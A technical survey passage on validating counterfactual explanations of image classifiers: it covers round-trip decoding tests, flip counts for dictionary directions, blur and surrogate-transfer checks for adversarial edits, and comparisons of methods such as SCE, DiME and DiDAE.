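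DiDAE explains the classifier through another encoder and a fitted probe, and both can introduce errors. If the probe estimates that the score rises by 4 per unit along (0, 1) but the classifier's margin rises by only 3, the step of 1.5 in the table takes the margin to −0.5 instead of +1, and the decision stays the same. A better-fitted probe would not help with a cue that the encoder doesn't represent. For example, a cue present only in the DINOv3 features that the ImageNet classifier read would have no direction in the CLIP dictionary, however much the classifier relied on it.

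*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) makes the edit further from the classifier, inside the image generator. Its diffusion model predicts a vector of concepts partway through each denoising step. The method replaces that vector with a target version and continues denoising. The concepts are easy to specify, but they belong to the generator, so measuring a separate classifier's response to them requires running it on the finished image.

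When the classifier is itself a linear head on Φ, DiDAE needs no fitted probe, because the classifier's weights give w and b. Its edits then have an exact effect on the classifier's scores, as Mirror-CFE's do, and can still follow one named direction at a time. The main remaining uncertainty is whether the decoded image has the representation that the edit specified.

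## Feeding the change back to see whether the network responds

A decoder can leave out part of an edit or draw something extra, so the head may assign one class to the edited representation while the whole network assigns another to the decoded picture. The round-trip test checks for this by running the picture through the original network and recording the new decision and the encoder's new representation.

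### The procedure

Let z be the original representation, r the requested difference and D the decoder. The encoder that produced z, E, may be the classifier's own or a separate one such as CLIP.

1. Decode z without an edit to get x₀ = D(z). Run the classifier on x₀ and compute z₀ = E(x₀).
2. Decode z + r to get x̃, using the same settings and the same inversion code or random noise.
3. Run the classifier on x̃ and record its decision and margin.
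4. Re-encode x̃ and compute the obtained difference, o = E(x̃) − z₀.
5. Compare o with r in direction, using the cosine o·r / (‖o‖ ‖r‖), and in length, using the ratio ‖o‖ / ‖r‖.

If the decoder renders the edit perfectly, both numbers in step 5 equal 1.

The classifier should receive the picture that people will see, after any rounding and resizing. In Bender and colleagues' experiments with tissue images, the decoder worked at 256 by 256 pixels and the classifier at 128 by 128. Shrinking a picture can remove fine patterns, so the classifier might respond differently to the larger version.

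When E is not the classifier's encoder, steps 3 and 4 use different networks. Re-encoding then shows whether E detects the change in the picture, but only the decision shows how the classifier responded.

### Why the unedited representation comes first

The requirement behind step 1 is one of three properties that *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023), a paper on causal models of images, derives from Judea Pearl's definition of counterfactuals. Composition requires that setting a variable to the value it already has leaves the image unchanged. Effectiveness requires that a variable set to a new value actually takes that value. Reversibility requires that undoing a change restores the original image.

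*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) measures composition as the pixel difference between an image and its version after such a null edit. It measures effectiveness by using a separate model to predict the edited property from the new image. The round-trip test re-encodes the image instead. It also measures the classifier's response, which none of the three properties covers.

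A good result on an unedited image is not enough. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a model gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility if it always returns the original image. Such a model would be useless for explanation because it ignores every edit.

Decoding alone can account for most of a method's apparent success. *Explaining Deep EEG Emotion Classifiers with Central Counterfactuals* (2026) applies the test to classifiers that infer emotions from recordings of brain activity. With a penalty that kept the latent code close to the original, 84 of 214 decoded recordings (39%) reached the target class after re-encoding. Only three of these came from the 133 recordings that the paper calls initially stable, a success rate of 2%. The other 81 recordings all reached the target, although the waveforms in this condition changed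 by an average of only 0.002, so most of the 81 had probably changed class through decoding alone. Without the penalty, the waveforms changed by an average of 0.283, and 109 of the 133 stable recordings reached the target.

When there is no edit, DiDAE's usual inversion reproduces the decoder's working image exactly. But for ImageNet photographs, that working image is a grid of CLIP features, which another network turns into pixels with some error. Bender and colleagues count a decision as changed if it differs from the decision on the original photograph, so reconstruction alone may have caused some of the changes they count.

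### An edit that works only on paper

In the previous section's reflection example, w was (3, 4), the original representation was (1, 0.5) and the margin was −5. The requested difference was (1.2, 1.6), which raises the margin by 10. Suppose the decoder reproduces the unedited image perfectly, but re-encoding the edited image gives (1.9, 0.9), a difference of only (0.9, 0.4) from the original. The table also expresses both differences in the directions used earlier, (1, 0) for dark hair and (0.6, 0.8) for a beard.

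| | Requested | Obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | (1.2, 1.6) | (0.9, 0.4) |
| Length | 2 | 0.98 |
| Change in beard | 2 | 0.5 |
| Change in dark hair | 0 | 0.6 |
| Final margin | +5 | −0.7 |

The requested change flips the decision when applied directly to the representation, but the classifier still gives the actual picture its original class. The cosine between the requested and obtained changes is 0.87, and the obtained change is about half the requested length. The decision didn't flip because the obtained change was too short. A change of length 2 in the obtained direction would have brought the margin to about +3.7, whereas a change of length 0.98 in exactly the requested direction would still have left it just below zero.

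Despite the cosine of 0.87, the picture contains only a quarter of the requested beard and has darker hair that was not part of the request. If the decoder responds in proportion, an edit about one sixth larger would flip the decision. The hair would then contribute over 40% of the rise in the margin, so a viewer who credited the beard alone would be wrong. Comparing the coefficients of named directions reveals this mixture, which the cosine alone does not show.

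Reconstruction error would change the calculation again. If the unedited picture re-encoded to (1.2, 0.6), its margin would already be −4. The edit would then account for a difference of (0.7, 0.3) and a 3.3 rise in the margin, and reconstruction would account for the remaining rise of 1.

### Counting flips for each direction

Bender and colleagues use the round-trip test to find which directions of a dictionary matter to a classifier. They start by fitting a linear model that predicts the classifier's margin yᵢ on image i from that image's dictionary coefficients aᵢ:

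minimise (1/N) Σ (β·aᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + λ Σ |βₖ|

The second sum penalises the sizes of the weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero. Only directions with a non-zero weight remain as candidates. For each candidate and each image, the method moves the coefficient to the limit of its observed range and applies three checks:

1. The edit is a latent flip if it takes the linear model's score across zero. Only these edits go to the decoder.
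2. It is an ambient flip if the real classifier also changes its decision on the decoded picture.
3. It is a verified flip if, in addition, re-encoding shows that the coefficient moved in the requested direction.

One of the tested classifiers distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats. Its training photographs were chosen to give it a known shortcut: the dictionary's water-jet direction was active in every fireboat photograph and inactive in every lifeboat photograph. Editing that direction produced 444 latent flips, 109 ambient flips and 92 verified flips. Another direction, which an automatic naming tool labelled "hertfordshire", produced 309 latent flips, the second-highest number, but only four verified flips.

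Bender and colleagues rank directions by verified flips, which changes the order. The water jet's lead over "hertfordshire" grows from less than 1.5 to 1 before decoding to 23 to 1 after verification, and "hertfordshire" no longer stands out as the second most important direction. About 21% of the water jet's latent flips passed all the checks, compared with 1% for "hertfordshire". A developer who relied on the latent counts could have spent time correcting a feature that has little effect on the classifier.

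Most of the water jet's losses, 335 of 444, came between the latent and ambient counts. The linear model may have mispredicted the classifier's response, because the two take input from different encoders, or the decoder may have rendered too little of the edit. Running the linear model on the re-encoded picture would help to separate these causes. If its prediction still flips but the classifier's does not, the linear model imitates the classifier poorly for that picture. If neither flips, the edit was probably lost in decoding.

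The last check is lenient because it tests only the sign of the coefficient's change. An edit meant to raise the coefficient by 0.30 still passes if the decoded picture raises it by only 0.01. If the coefficient moved up or down at random, about half the edits would pass, or around 55 of the water jet's 109 ambient flips. The actual number was 92, which is far higher, but reporting how much of the intended change each picture achieved would show the edits' effects more clearly.

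### Mirror-CFE's two measures of faithfulness

Chowdhury and colleagues measure the size of the mismatch instead of counting flips. Their feature reconstruction distance is the decoder's feature reconstruction loss, which measures how far the picture's representation is from the edited one. Their confidence gap is the absolute difference between the head's confidence on the edited representation and the whole classifier's confidence on the picture.

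| Measure | Digits | Clothing | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature reconstruction distance | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.085 |
| Confidence gap | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.015 |

On average, the classifier's confidence is within about 2.4 percentage points of the intended value. In the worked example, the gap would be 66 points, because the intended confidence was 99.3% and the classifier gave the picture 33%.

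The feature distances are harder to interpret. Chowdhury and colleagues define the measure as a straight-line distance but label the results L1, the sum of the absolute differences. For a representation with 512 entries, the L1 distance can be up to 23 times the straight-line distance. It would also help to know the length of the requested edits, since an error of 0.085 is small for an edit of length 2 but large for one of length 0.1.

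The two measures are useful together because the confidence gap can be zero even when the representation is wrong. If the obtained difference in the example had been (2, 1), the margin would have reached the intended +5, but the picture would have contained 1.25 units of beard and 1.25 of dark hair instead of two units of beard. The error would have shown up as a feature distance of 1.

Low values are also less surprising for Mirror-CFE than for another method, because its decoder is trained directly to reduce both kinds of mismatch. Low values confirm that the training worked but do not rule out the adversarial images described earlier.

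### Adding an explanation directly to the image

*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) presents semantic pullbacks, a method that computes a pattern in pixel space and adds it to the image without using a decoder.

For a given input x, many networks act like a single matrix W(x), apart from offsets. The matrix depends on x because the input determines which units are active. If u is a vector that selects the target class, that class's score is

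u·W(x)x = ν·x, where ν = W(x)ᵀu

The vector ν, the pullback, assigns a weight to each pixel value, as w does in a linear classifier. In a network with ordinary ReLU units, which block negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged, ν equals the gradient and tends to look like noise.

Satkiewicz and colleagues therefore soften the units when they compute ν. They give each unit a weight of Φ(a/τ) instead of counting it as fully on or off, where a is the unit's input, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ is 0.6. A unit with an input of −0.3 would contribute nothing to the ordinary gradient, but its softened weight is 0.31. The softening changes only the explanation, not how the network classifies images.

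They then take a few steps along the softened pullback, typically five, and recompute the pullback after each step. With the class "ostrich" as the target, ten steps added recognisable necks, eyes and beaks to photographs that contained no ostrich. The same procedure with ordinary gradients mostly produced noise.

The round-trip test is simpler here because there is no reconstruction error. The altered image goes straight into the classifier, and subtracting the original image's representation from the altered image's gives the obtained difference. We still need to run the classifier because W(x) changes with the image and the softened pullback is not the network's exact gradient. There is no requested difference to compare with, since the method specifies a class rather than a new representation.

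Satkiewicz and colleagues use the altered images for visual comparison and evaluate the underlying patterns in other ways. One measure, infidelity, compares the score change an explanation predicts for a disturbed image with the change that actually occurs. On the image classifier ResNet50, average infidelity was 5.4 for repeated pullback steps and 29.5 for repeated gradient steps (lower is better). A single softened pullback scored 6.0, so most of the improvement came from the softening. These figures support the patterns as descriptions of the network's local behaviour, but they do not show that adding a pattern changes the network's decision.

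A less favourable result is that explanations for the target class and for a randomly chosen class were more similar with pullback steps (0.212) than with gradient steps (0.002). Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the classes share visual features. If so, the pattern may be less informative about what separates the target from a particular alternative. Adding the pattern for a different class would be a useful comparison.

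### Controls for the edit

A flip is more informative if other edits of the same size do not produce one. The simplest control is to draw random directions, scale them to the length of r, and decode and classify the results in the same way. If 60% of the intended edits change the decision and 55% of the random ones do too, the choice of direction makes little difference. The flips may occur because the decoder produces odd pictures whenever it receives an unusual representation.

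Random directions are a weak control in a large space because they barely affect the margin. With a linear head, we can also choose a direction that should not affect it at all. In the worked example, (1.6, −1.2) has length 2 and changes the margin by 4.8 − 4.8 = 0. If the picture decoded from this edit changes the decision, the decoder has added something that the classifier uses. The reverse of the counterfactual edit, (−1.2, −1.6), should move the representation further from the boundary.

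Shuffled differences are more realistic than random ones. If each image has its own requested difference, a researcher can give it the difference calculated for another image. This would not work well for Mirror-CFE in a two-class task, because every difference lies along the same line. Shuffling the entries within the vector would work better there, since it keeps the vector's length but scrambles its direction. If the requested differences are averages over many pairs of images, a researcher can also randomly reverse the signs of the pairs' differences and average them again.

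Two requested differences of equal length may have very different lengths after decoding. If a random direction has little effect on the decoder's output, the decoded picture will resemble the original and the classifier will keep its decision. The control then tests the decoder more than the classifier, so researchers should also compare the lengths of the obtained differences, and preferably the amount of visible change.

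The fireboat counts provide a partial control of this kind. The water jet and "hertfordshire" edits both moved a coefficient to its limit, passed the same latent check and went through the same decoder, but the water jet edit produced 92 verified flips and the "hertfordshire" edit produced four. It is therefore unlikely that the water jet edit worked only because any large edit confuses the decoder or the classifier.

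### Increasing the edit in steps

Applying an edit gradually is another way to test it. With a linear head, the margin calculated from the edited representation rises in a straight line, so each quarter of the edit in the worked example should add 2.5. The margins of the decoded pictures show where the classifier's response departs from that line. If they stop rising halfway, the decoder may be unable to draw a stronger version of the feature.

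Chowdhury and colleagues' animations allow this kind of comparison. In one, the classifier had mistaken a handwritten 4 for a 9. Its confidence that the digit was a 4 rose sharply at a step factor of nearly 0.8, when the top of the digit bent upwards. With two classes, the edited representation crosses the boundary at a step factor of 0.5, so the decoder may not have drawn the feature that mattered until well after the crossing.

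In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (from the computer vision conference WACV, 2026), Penzel and Denzler measure how much a classifier's output changes as one property of an image, such as fur colour, is gradually changed. They use an image-editing model to change the property, increasing the strength of the instruction in equal steps. They then run the classifier on every picture and average the absolute rate at which its output changes. A score of 0.01 means the output changes by an average of one percentage point per step.

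The experiment used three classifiers of cats and dogs. One was trained on the original photographs, and the other two on subsets in which fur colour predicted the animal. The table shows the results for one photograph of a light-furred dog as the fur or the background became darker.

| Training photographs | Score for fur | Decision changed | Score for background | Decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
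| Original selection | 0.0099 | No | 0.00060 | No |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | Yes | 0.00006 | No |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | Yes | 0.00013 | No |

Fur colour had a much larger effect than the background in all three classifiers. The scores for fur hardly distinguished the biased classifiers from the unbiased one, but the changes of decision did. The scores separated the classifiers better over all the test images of dark-furred cats, where they were 0.0015 for the unbiased classifier and 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased ones.

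To check that a response is systematic, Penzel and Denzler shuffle the outputs among the steps 10,000 times and recompute the score each time. Suppose the outputs are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Neighbouring outputs differ by 0.1 in this order, but by an average of 0.275 in the order 0.3, 0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.4. A smooth response therefore stands out from its shuffled versions. Every result in the table, including the background scores, passed this test at the 0.01 level, so a response can be statistically significant but far too small to matter to the decision.

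A network can respond to a change even if its output doesn't rise or fall steadily. Penzel and Denzler give the example of an age classifier shown a young person whose hair changes from brown to grey to white. The predicted age might rise as the hair turns grey, then fall because white or platinum hair is fashionable among young people. Comparing only the first and last pictures would miss this. They also photographed toy animals on a turntable. CLIP's match with the correct name rose and fell as the toys rotated, and was best when they were side-on.

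Like any other generator, the editing model may change more than the requested property. Penzel and Denzler avoided this problem in a skin lesion experiment by blending real coloured patches into melanoma images and gradually making the patches more opaque. In the biased training data, half of the harmless moles had such patches. A ResNet18 trained on these data had an average score of 0.00531, compared with 0.00061 for one trained without patches. The biased network's average prediction also changed from melanoma to harmless. The other three types of network showed the same pattern.

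Penzel and Denzler also tested how well their score predicted whether an edit would change a classifier's output. For the two biased classifiers of cats and dogs, it was right 84% and 82% of the time, while the best of six conventional methods reached 68% and 67%. The comparison favours their score because they calculate it from the classifier's outputs during the edit, while the predictions from the conventional methods used only the change in their heat maps.

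The score assumes that equal increases in instruction strength produce equal changes in the property, but an editing model may do almost nothing at first and then darken the fur all at once. We could re-encode each picture to measure the coefficient, then plot the classifier's margin against that measurement instead of the requested strength. This would show whether a sudden jump came from the classifier or from the editor.

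### What each outcome supports

The decision and the re-encoded representation can disagree, and each combination points to a different explanation.

| Outcome | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The unedited picture already gets another class | Reconstruction affects the decision, so a later flip may not be due to the edit |
| Neither the component nor the decision changes | The decoder did not draw the edit, so the classifier remains untested |
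| The component moves but the decision stays the same | This amount of change is not enough for this image |
| The decision changes but the component does not move as requested | Something else in the picture probably changed the decision |
| The component moves and the decision changes | The edit produced a picture with both effects |
| Control edits flip the decision just as often | The chosen direction has no special influence |

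Changing a component may affect the classifier's output without changing its decision, as changing hair colour and gender did for DiDAE's portraits. In such cases, the margin is more informative than the decision. An edit that raises the margin from −5 to −0.7 has a large effect even though the class stays the same.

A full pass shows that the coefficient moved and the decision changed, but not that the visible meaning of the picture caused the new decision. For example, in Bender and colleagues' classifier of freight and passenger cars, a direction automatically named "tracks" produced 40 verified flips, which suggests that the classifier uses rails to recognise freight cars. But the pictures typically showed a view straight down a receding track, often with no car at all, and the classifier classified the empty track as a freight car. This may be due to the rails, the perspective, the missing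 passenger car or some other part of the new scene.

The name of a direction can also be misleading. The top-ranked direction for the same classifier was called "bin", but editing it changed the body of the car. Re-encoding cannot correct such a label, because it measures the same coefficient again, whatever that coefficient represents. It also cannot rule out that a faint pattern in the pixels moves the coefficient and changes the decision, while the visible edit affects neither.

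## Telling an explanation from an adversarial example

Searching a latent space makes faint patterns that pass the round-trip test rarer but doesn't eliminate them, so researchers have devised further tests.

### Matching a representation without matching its content

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source photograph x, such as a car, and a guide photograph g, such as a dog. They then searched for an image x′ that solves

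minimise ‖F(x′) − F(g)‖² subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| < δ for every pixel value i

Here F gives the network's representation at a chosen layer, and δ was usually 10 of the 255 brightness steps. The result looks like the car but has nearly the same representation as the dog.

This search does not use class labels, but the image classifier CaffeNet still gave the altered source the guide's class for 95 of 100 random pairs. For several other networks, the figure was 97% to 100%.

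The representations of these images did not look unusual either. For 71% of the pairs in CaffeNet, the altered image's representation had the same three nearest neighbours as the guide's. When Sabour and colleagues turned representations from late layers back into images, the results resembled the guide. A decoder that receives such a representation may therefore draw a dog even though people see a car in the encoded photograph.

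Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account of adversarial examples does not seem to explain why small changes to a source image can bring its representation close to a guide image's. With a linear approximation of the network around the source image, the changes could reduce the distance to the guide by only about 20%, while with the real network they reduced it by at least half in most layers. Training is not the whole cause either, because the remaining distance in a late layer was 12% of the original both in the trained network and in one with random orthogonal weights. The method failed on some handwritten digits and low-resolution images unless the changes became visible.

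Vision transformers have the same weakness. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024), which studies the ImageBind model, reports that unnoticeable changes can give an image the representation of any other image. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (Shams, Islam and colleagues, 2025) tests this on photographs of the retina. The classifier's accuracy fell from 81.3% to about 6%, even when no pixel value could change by more than 0.02. The altered images' representations had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 with those of the target images and 0.34 with those of the originals.

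These representations supported 81.3% accuracy on unaltered photographs, so Shams and colleagues go too far in concluding that they are not semantically meaningful. But two images with matching representations may still differ in content if an optimiser helped produce one of them, and most methods for making counterfactuals use an optimiser, either on each image or while training a decoder.

Preprocessing can also make visibly different images identical before they reach the encoder, as *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) describes. For example, if software halves an image's width and height by averaging two-by-two blocks of pixels, a block with two black and two white pixels gives the same result as four mid-grey ones. Part of the difference people see in a full-size counterfactual may therefore never reach the classifier.

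### Realistic pictures can also be adversarial

A search that stays on the data manifold avoids most noise, but classifiers also make mistakes on realistic images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, define an on-manifold adversarial example as a realistic, altered image that the classifier no longer assigns to class y, even though y is still the most probable true class. To find such images, they encode the original as z and solve

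maximise loss(f(D(z + ζ)), y) subject to |ζⱼ| ≤ 0.3 for every entry j

This search is nearly the same as Latent-CF's. It differs mainly by moving away from the original class instead of towards a chosen one, limiting the size of the step, and using a separate generator for each class so that the true class should not change.

Stutz and colleagues tested this on a synthetic set of letters whose manifold they knew exactly. Ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold almost at right angles, and the nearest realistic image was nearly always the original. On-manifold examples were much harder to find but existed on all four datasets, including a handwritten 8 without its tail and a pullover without its collar. Stutz and colleagues regard on-manifold examples as ordinary generalisation errors, and training on them improved the classifiers' accuracy.

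Like Freiesleben's, this definition covers informative pictures, such as a portrait in which an added watermark changes the decision but not the true class. To tell a shortcut from an accident, we have to know whether the same change alters the decision generally or only at one point.

A made-up classifier illustrates the difference. Let t measure how dark the hair in a portrait is, and let the margin for "not blond" be

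m(t) = t − 1 + 0.9 sin(10πt)

The classifier generally responds to darker hair, but its margin also has a rapid ripple.

| Darkness t | Margin | Margin without the ripple |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.95 |
| 0.15 | −1.75 | −0.85 |
| 0.25 | +0.15 | −0.75 |
| 0.35 | −1.55 | −0.65 |
| 1.05 | +0.95 | +0.05 |

Every point in the table is a realistic portrait. A gradient search with small steps gets stuck near t = 0.05, just short of the boundary. A search that jumps over the first dip may stop at t = 0.25, where the decision has changed but the hair is hardly darker. The decision changes back at t = 0.35. Averaging the margin over a window of width 0.2 removes the ripple, and the boundary then lies at t = 1, where the hair is clearly darker.

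### The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues designed the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) to follow these broad trends. Ideally, it would use the smoothed gradient

g = (∇f) ∗ k

which averages the classifier's gradient over nearby images, with weights given by a kernel k. Computing this average directly would take too long, so SCE trains a distilled surrogate, f̂, to imitate the classifier f. The training includes adversarially altered images, blends of two images and softened labels, and the surrogate uses smoother activation functions. All of this encourages gradients that change gradually.

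SCE then searches as follows:

1. Add noise to the current image, remove it with a diffusion model, and compute the surrogate's score.
2. Pass the gradient back through the denoising steps and use it to change the image. The diffusion model suppresses parts of the gradient that would lead away from realistic images.
3. Block any change that repeats an earlier counterfactual for the same photograph.
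4. Restore the original pixels in regions that do not need to change. A penalty on the total pixel difference also keeps the edit small.
5. Run the real classifier. Stop if its score has crossed a chosen threshold, and otherwise return to step 1.

Suppose a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. If the first counterfactual removes the bow tie, step 3 keeps the bow tie in place during the second search, which might then remove the hat. After processing the whole dataset, SCE groups similar changes and ranks the groups by the size of their average change.

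Step 5 checks the unsmoothed classifier, so the search can still stop on a ripple. If the threshold were zero, the search in the example above would follow the smoothed trend in steps of 0.05 and stop at t = 0.25. Requiring a larger margin makes this less likely.

Steps 3 and 4 also work best when features occupy different parts of the image. Bender, Kunz and colleagues say in their later paper on DiDAE that these mechanisms fail when features overlap. For example, blocking one region cannot easily separate hair colour from apparent gender, because both affect the hair.

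### Blurring the picture and testing again

Blurring should destroy faint noise but leave a visible change such as a smile mostly intact. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore apply a Gaussian blur to each counterfactual and run the classifier again:

denoised validity = blurred counterfactuals assigned to the target class / all counterfactuals

They treat a large drop from ordinary validity as a sign of adversarial noise. The table gives validity before and after blurring.

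| Method | Digits | Clothing | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% → 74% | 100% → 88% | 99% → 99% |
| ExpGAN | 100% → 61% | 99% → 82% | 60% → 50% |
| C3LT | 100% → 79% | 100% → 87% | 99% → 99% |
| REVISE | 2% → 15% | 19% → 8% | 11% → 37% |
| Mirror-CFE, first change | 100% → 99% | 99% → 99% | 99% → 99% |
| Mirror-CFE, reflection | 100% → 99% | 99% → 96% | 99% → 98% |

PGD is an adversarial attack, so a good test should reject its images. Yet they score almost the same as those from C3LT, which Chowdhury and colleagues consider the most sensible of the five methods they compared with their own. ExpGAN's images look like the target class, but they survive blurring less often than PGD's. Mirror-CFE's first counterfactuals score 99% throughout, although the researchers describe several of the clothing and blood cell examples as adversarial.

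Blurring can also change the decision by itself. REVISE's validity on blood cells rose from 11% to 37% after blurring, so the blur must have pushed some images into the target class. Blurring the original photograph and the unedited reconstruction by the same amount would reveal this effect. If a classifier relies on fine hair texture or a tiny lesion, blurring may also cause the opposite error by removing the feature that a faithful counterfactual changed.

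The test works for some adversarial images. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes almost empty pictures that CLIP matches closely with a caption, and the match is sensitive to blur, cropping, resizing and compression. Other adversarial images withstand some disturbance. *Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models*, another 2024 paper on ImageBind, describes photographs of parachutes altered to match the representations of other classes, such as a church. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 did not correct their classification. Noise does not remove a pattern as blurring can, but the result shows that an adversarial image need not depend on the exact value of every pixel.

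### Asking a second model

Noise that exploits one network's particular weights may not affect another network. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues therefore distil a second surrogate from the classifier, starting from different random weights, and calculate the non-adversarial rate:

NA = counterfactuals that flip both models / counterfactuals that flip the classifier

They compared SCE with three other diffusion methods. ACE, the method behind the frowning experiment described earlier, filters the classifier's gradient through a diffusion model. DiME uses the gradient to guide the denoising, and FastDiME is a faster version of DiME. The comparison included a dataset of synthetic squares and a set of portraits with a planted copyright tag that was correlated with smiling.

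A method can have a high NA even if it rarely changes a decision. On the squares, ACE had an NA of 100% but flipped only 3.4% of the images. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that flip both models. The table lists this share first, then the flip rate and NA in brackets, all as percentages.

| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 97 (99, 98) | 91 (100, 91) | 78 (100, 78) | 75 (81, 92.6) |
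| Blond hair | 41 (51, 80.4) | 59 (92, 64.1) | 39 (75, 52.3) | 89 (91, 97.8) |
| Smiling, planted tag, ResNet-18 | 19 (34, 55.9) | 11 (88.5, 12.4) | 9 (57.5, 14.8) | 94 (94, 100) |
| Smiling, planted tag, vision transformer | 32 (59, 54.6) | 14 (90, 15.6) | 8 (75, 10.7) | 42 (66.5, 63.9) |
| Squares | 3 (3.4, 100) | 9 (31.9, 28.4) | 9 (24, 36.7) | 96 (100, 96.1) |
| Tissue images | 16 (56.5, 29.2) | 41 (93, 44.6) | 47 (77.5, 60) | 53 (53, 100) |

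DiME usually changes the ResNet-18's decision on the tagged portraits, but about seven in eight of those changes do not transfer. Only 11% of its attempts both change the decision and transfer, compared with 94% for SCE. SCE has the highest combined rate on five of the six tasks. It has the lowest on ordinary smiling, because it fails to flip 19% of the portraits.

Transfer is easier when a task has only two classes, as all of these do. Sabour and colleagues found that other networks misclassified 54% of their altered images, but usually not as the guide's class. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so an image that merely confuses the surrogate may count as a transferred flip. The surrogate may also have disagreed with the classifier about the original photograph, so it would be better to count only photographs that both models initially assign to the source class.

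### Checking whether the main feature changed

A flip can transfer and still give a misleading account of what matters most to the classifier. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues address this with the dominant rate, which they use when a task has two known features that compete:

DR = R_actual / R_true

R_true is how often the classifier follows the dominant feature when the two features conflict. R_actual is how often the counterfactuals change the dominant feature. If a classifier follows the background in 80% of conflicts, but only 60% of the counterfactuals change the background, DR is 60/80, or 75%.

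| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, planted tag, ResNet-18 | 70.0% | 74.7% | 86.6% | 81.7% |
| Smiling, planted tag, vision transformer | 100.0% | 87.5% | 91.7% | 100.0% |
| Squares | 36.7% | 0.0% | 7.4% | 103.9% |
| Tissue images | 12.8% | 2.1% | 64.5% | 64.8% |

On the squares, the other three methods mostly missed the background, the classifier's main cue. But a higher score is not always better. In the 80% example, a method that always changed the background would score 125%, although it would overstate the background's role. The DiDAE paper replaces DR with a measure called unbiasedness,

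exp(−|ln r|)

where r is a similar ratio based on which feature changed more. A ratio of 1.25 gives 80%, and a ratio of 0.75 gives 75%, so both kinds of error lower the score.

Both measures use totals, and a method could change the right features at the right overall rate but in the wrong photographs. Someone also has to name the two features in advance and measure them with another model. Even faint noise might move those measurements slightly. That effect could help explain why FastDiME has the highest DR on the tagged portraits with the ResNet-18, although only 14.8% of its flips there transfer.

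NA and unbiasedness can differ sharply. In the DiDAE paper's experiment on blond hair, 95.4% of the flips from DAE, which uses one edit direction per classifier, transferred to the surrogate, but DAE's unbiasedness was only 24%.

### Which parts of SCE matter

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues removed one part at a time and repeated the experiment on the squares to see what each part contributes. Diversity measures how differently two counterfactuals change the same image.

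| Version | Flip rate | NA | Both models flipped | DR | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCE | 100% | 96.1% | 96% | 103.9% | 95.5% |
| No diffusion projection | 48.5% | 41.4% | 20% | 55.1% | 74.8% |
| No smoothing | 2% | 50% | 1% | 0% | 37% |
| No sparsity mechanism | 100% | 93.6% | 94% | 25.8% | 6.5% |
| No lock on earlier changes | 98% | 89% | 87% | 90.5% | 7.4% |

Without the diffusion model, NA falls from 96.1% to 41.4%, and only a fifth of all attempts flip both models. Keeping the search near realistic images therefore provides strong but incomplete protection against adversarial flips.

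Without smoothing, the search almost never changes the decision, probably because it gets stuck on flat regions or small local peaks like the one at t = 0.05. Smoothing's clearest benefit here is that it helps the search reach the boundary. The NA of 50% is based on only 2% of attempts, too few to tell whether smoothing also prevents adversarial flips.

Removing the sparsity mechanism hardly changes NA but lowers DR to 25.8%. The counterfactuals still flip both models' predictions but seldom show the background as the main cue. The synthetic squares vary in only four ways, so each part of the method may matter more or less on photographs.

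### Whether the score favours SCE

SCE searches for counterfactuals with one distilled surrogate, and NA scores them with another. Both surrogates learn to imitate the same classifier, so if distillation smooths away similar details each time, a change that moves the first surrogate's output is likely to move the second's as well. ACE, DiME and FastDiME use the original classifier's gradients, so they may find patterns that neither surrogate has learned.

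Some of those patterns could be genuine. Suppose the classifier relies on a faint scanner mark that the scoring surrogate has not learned to use. A counterfactual that adds the mark would be faithful to the classifier, but it would count as adversarial under NA. NA measures whether distillation preserves a response, which is related to faithfulness but not the same.

Some results suggest that SCE's advantage is not automatic. On ordinary smiling, ACE has a higher NA than SCE (98% against 92.6%). SCE's counterfactuals were also the most useful for correcting classifiers in the original comparison, where the final accuracy test used real images and no surrogate.

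A more direct test would be to run the other methods on SCE's surrogate and see how much their NA improves. Another would be to score all four methods with a different type of network trained on the original labels. But that network might not learn the same shortcut, and then counterfactuals that expose the shortcut would score worse.

### Meaningless changes that transfer

The DiDAE paper repeated the comparison in October 2026. Two of its authors, Sidney Bender and Klaus-Robert Müller, had also worked on SCE. The table gives the share of photographs for which each method's best attempt flipped the predictions of both the classifier and a surrogate.

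| Method | Squares | Blond hair | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.2% | 25.0% | 19.0% |
| DiME | 8.0% | 19.5% | 49.5% |
| FastDiME | 6.9% | 8.4% | 34.6% |
| SCE | 92.1% | 96.5% | 43.0% |
| DiDAE | 81.9% | 58.9% | 58.3% |

SCE still did far better than the older methods on squares and portraits. It did worse than DiME on tissue images, but the researchers ran each method only once there.

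SCE also scores much better than DiDAE on this measure for blond hair, but the edited portraits don't seem to support that ranking. Bender, Kunz and colleagues picked 16 portraits at random and published every attempt by every method. SCE changed the decision reliably, but often by giving the faces masks and textures that no real photograph would contain. DiDAE's edits usually changed hair colour or apparent gender in a natural way, even when the decision stayed the same.

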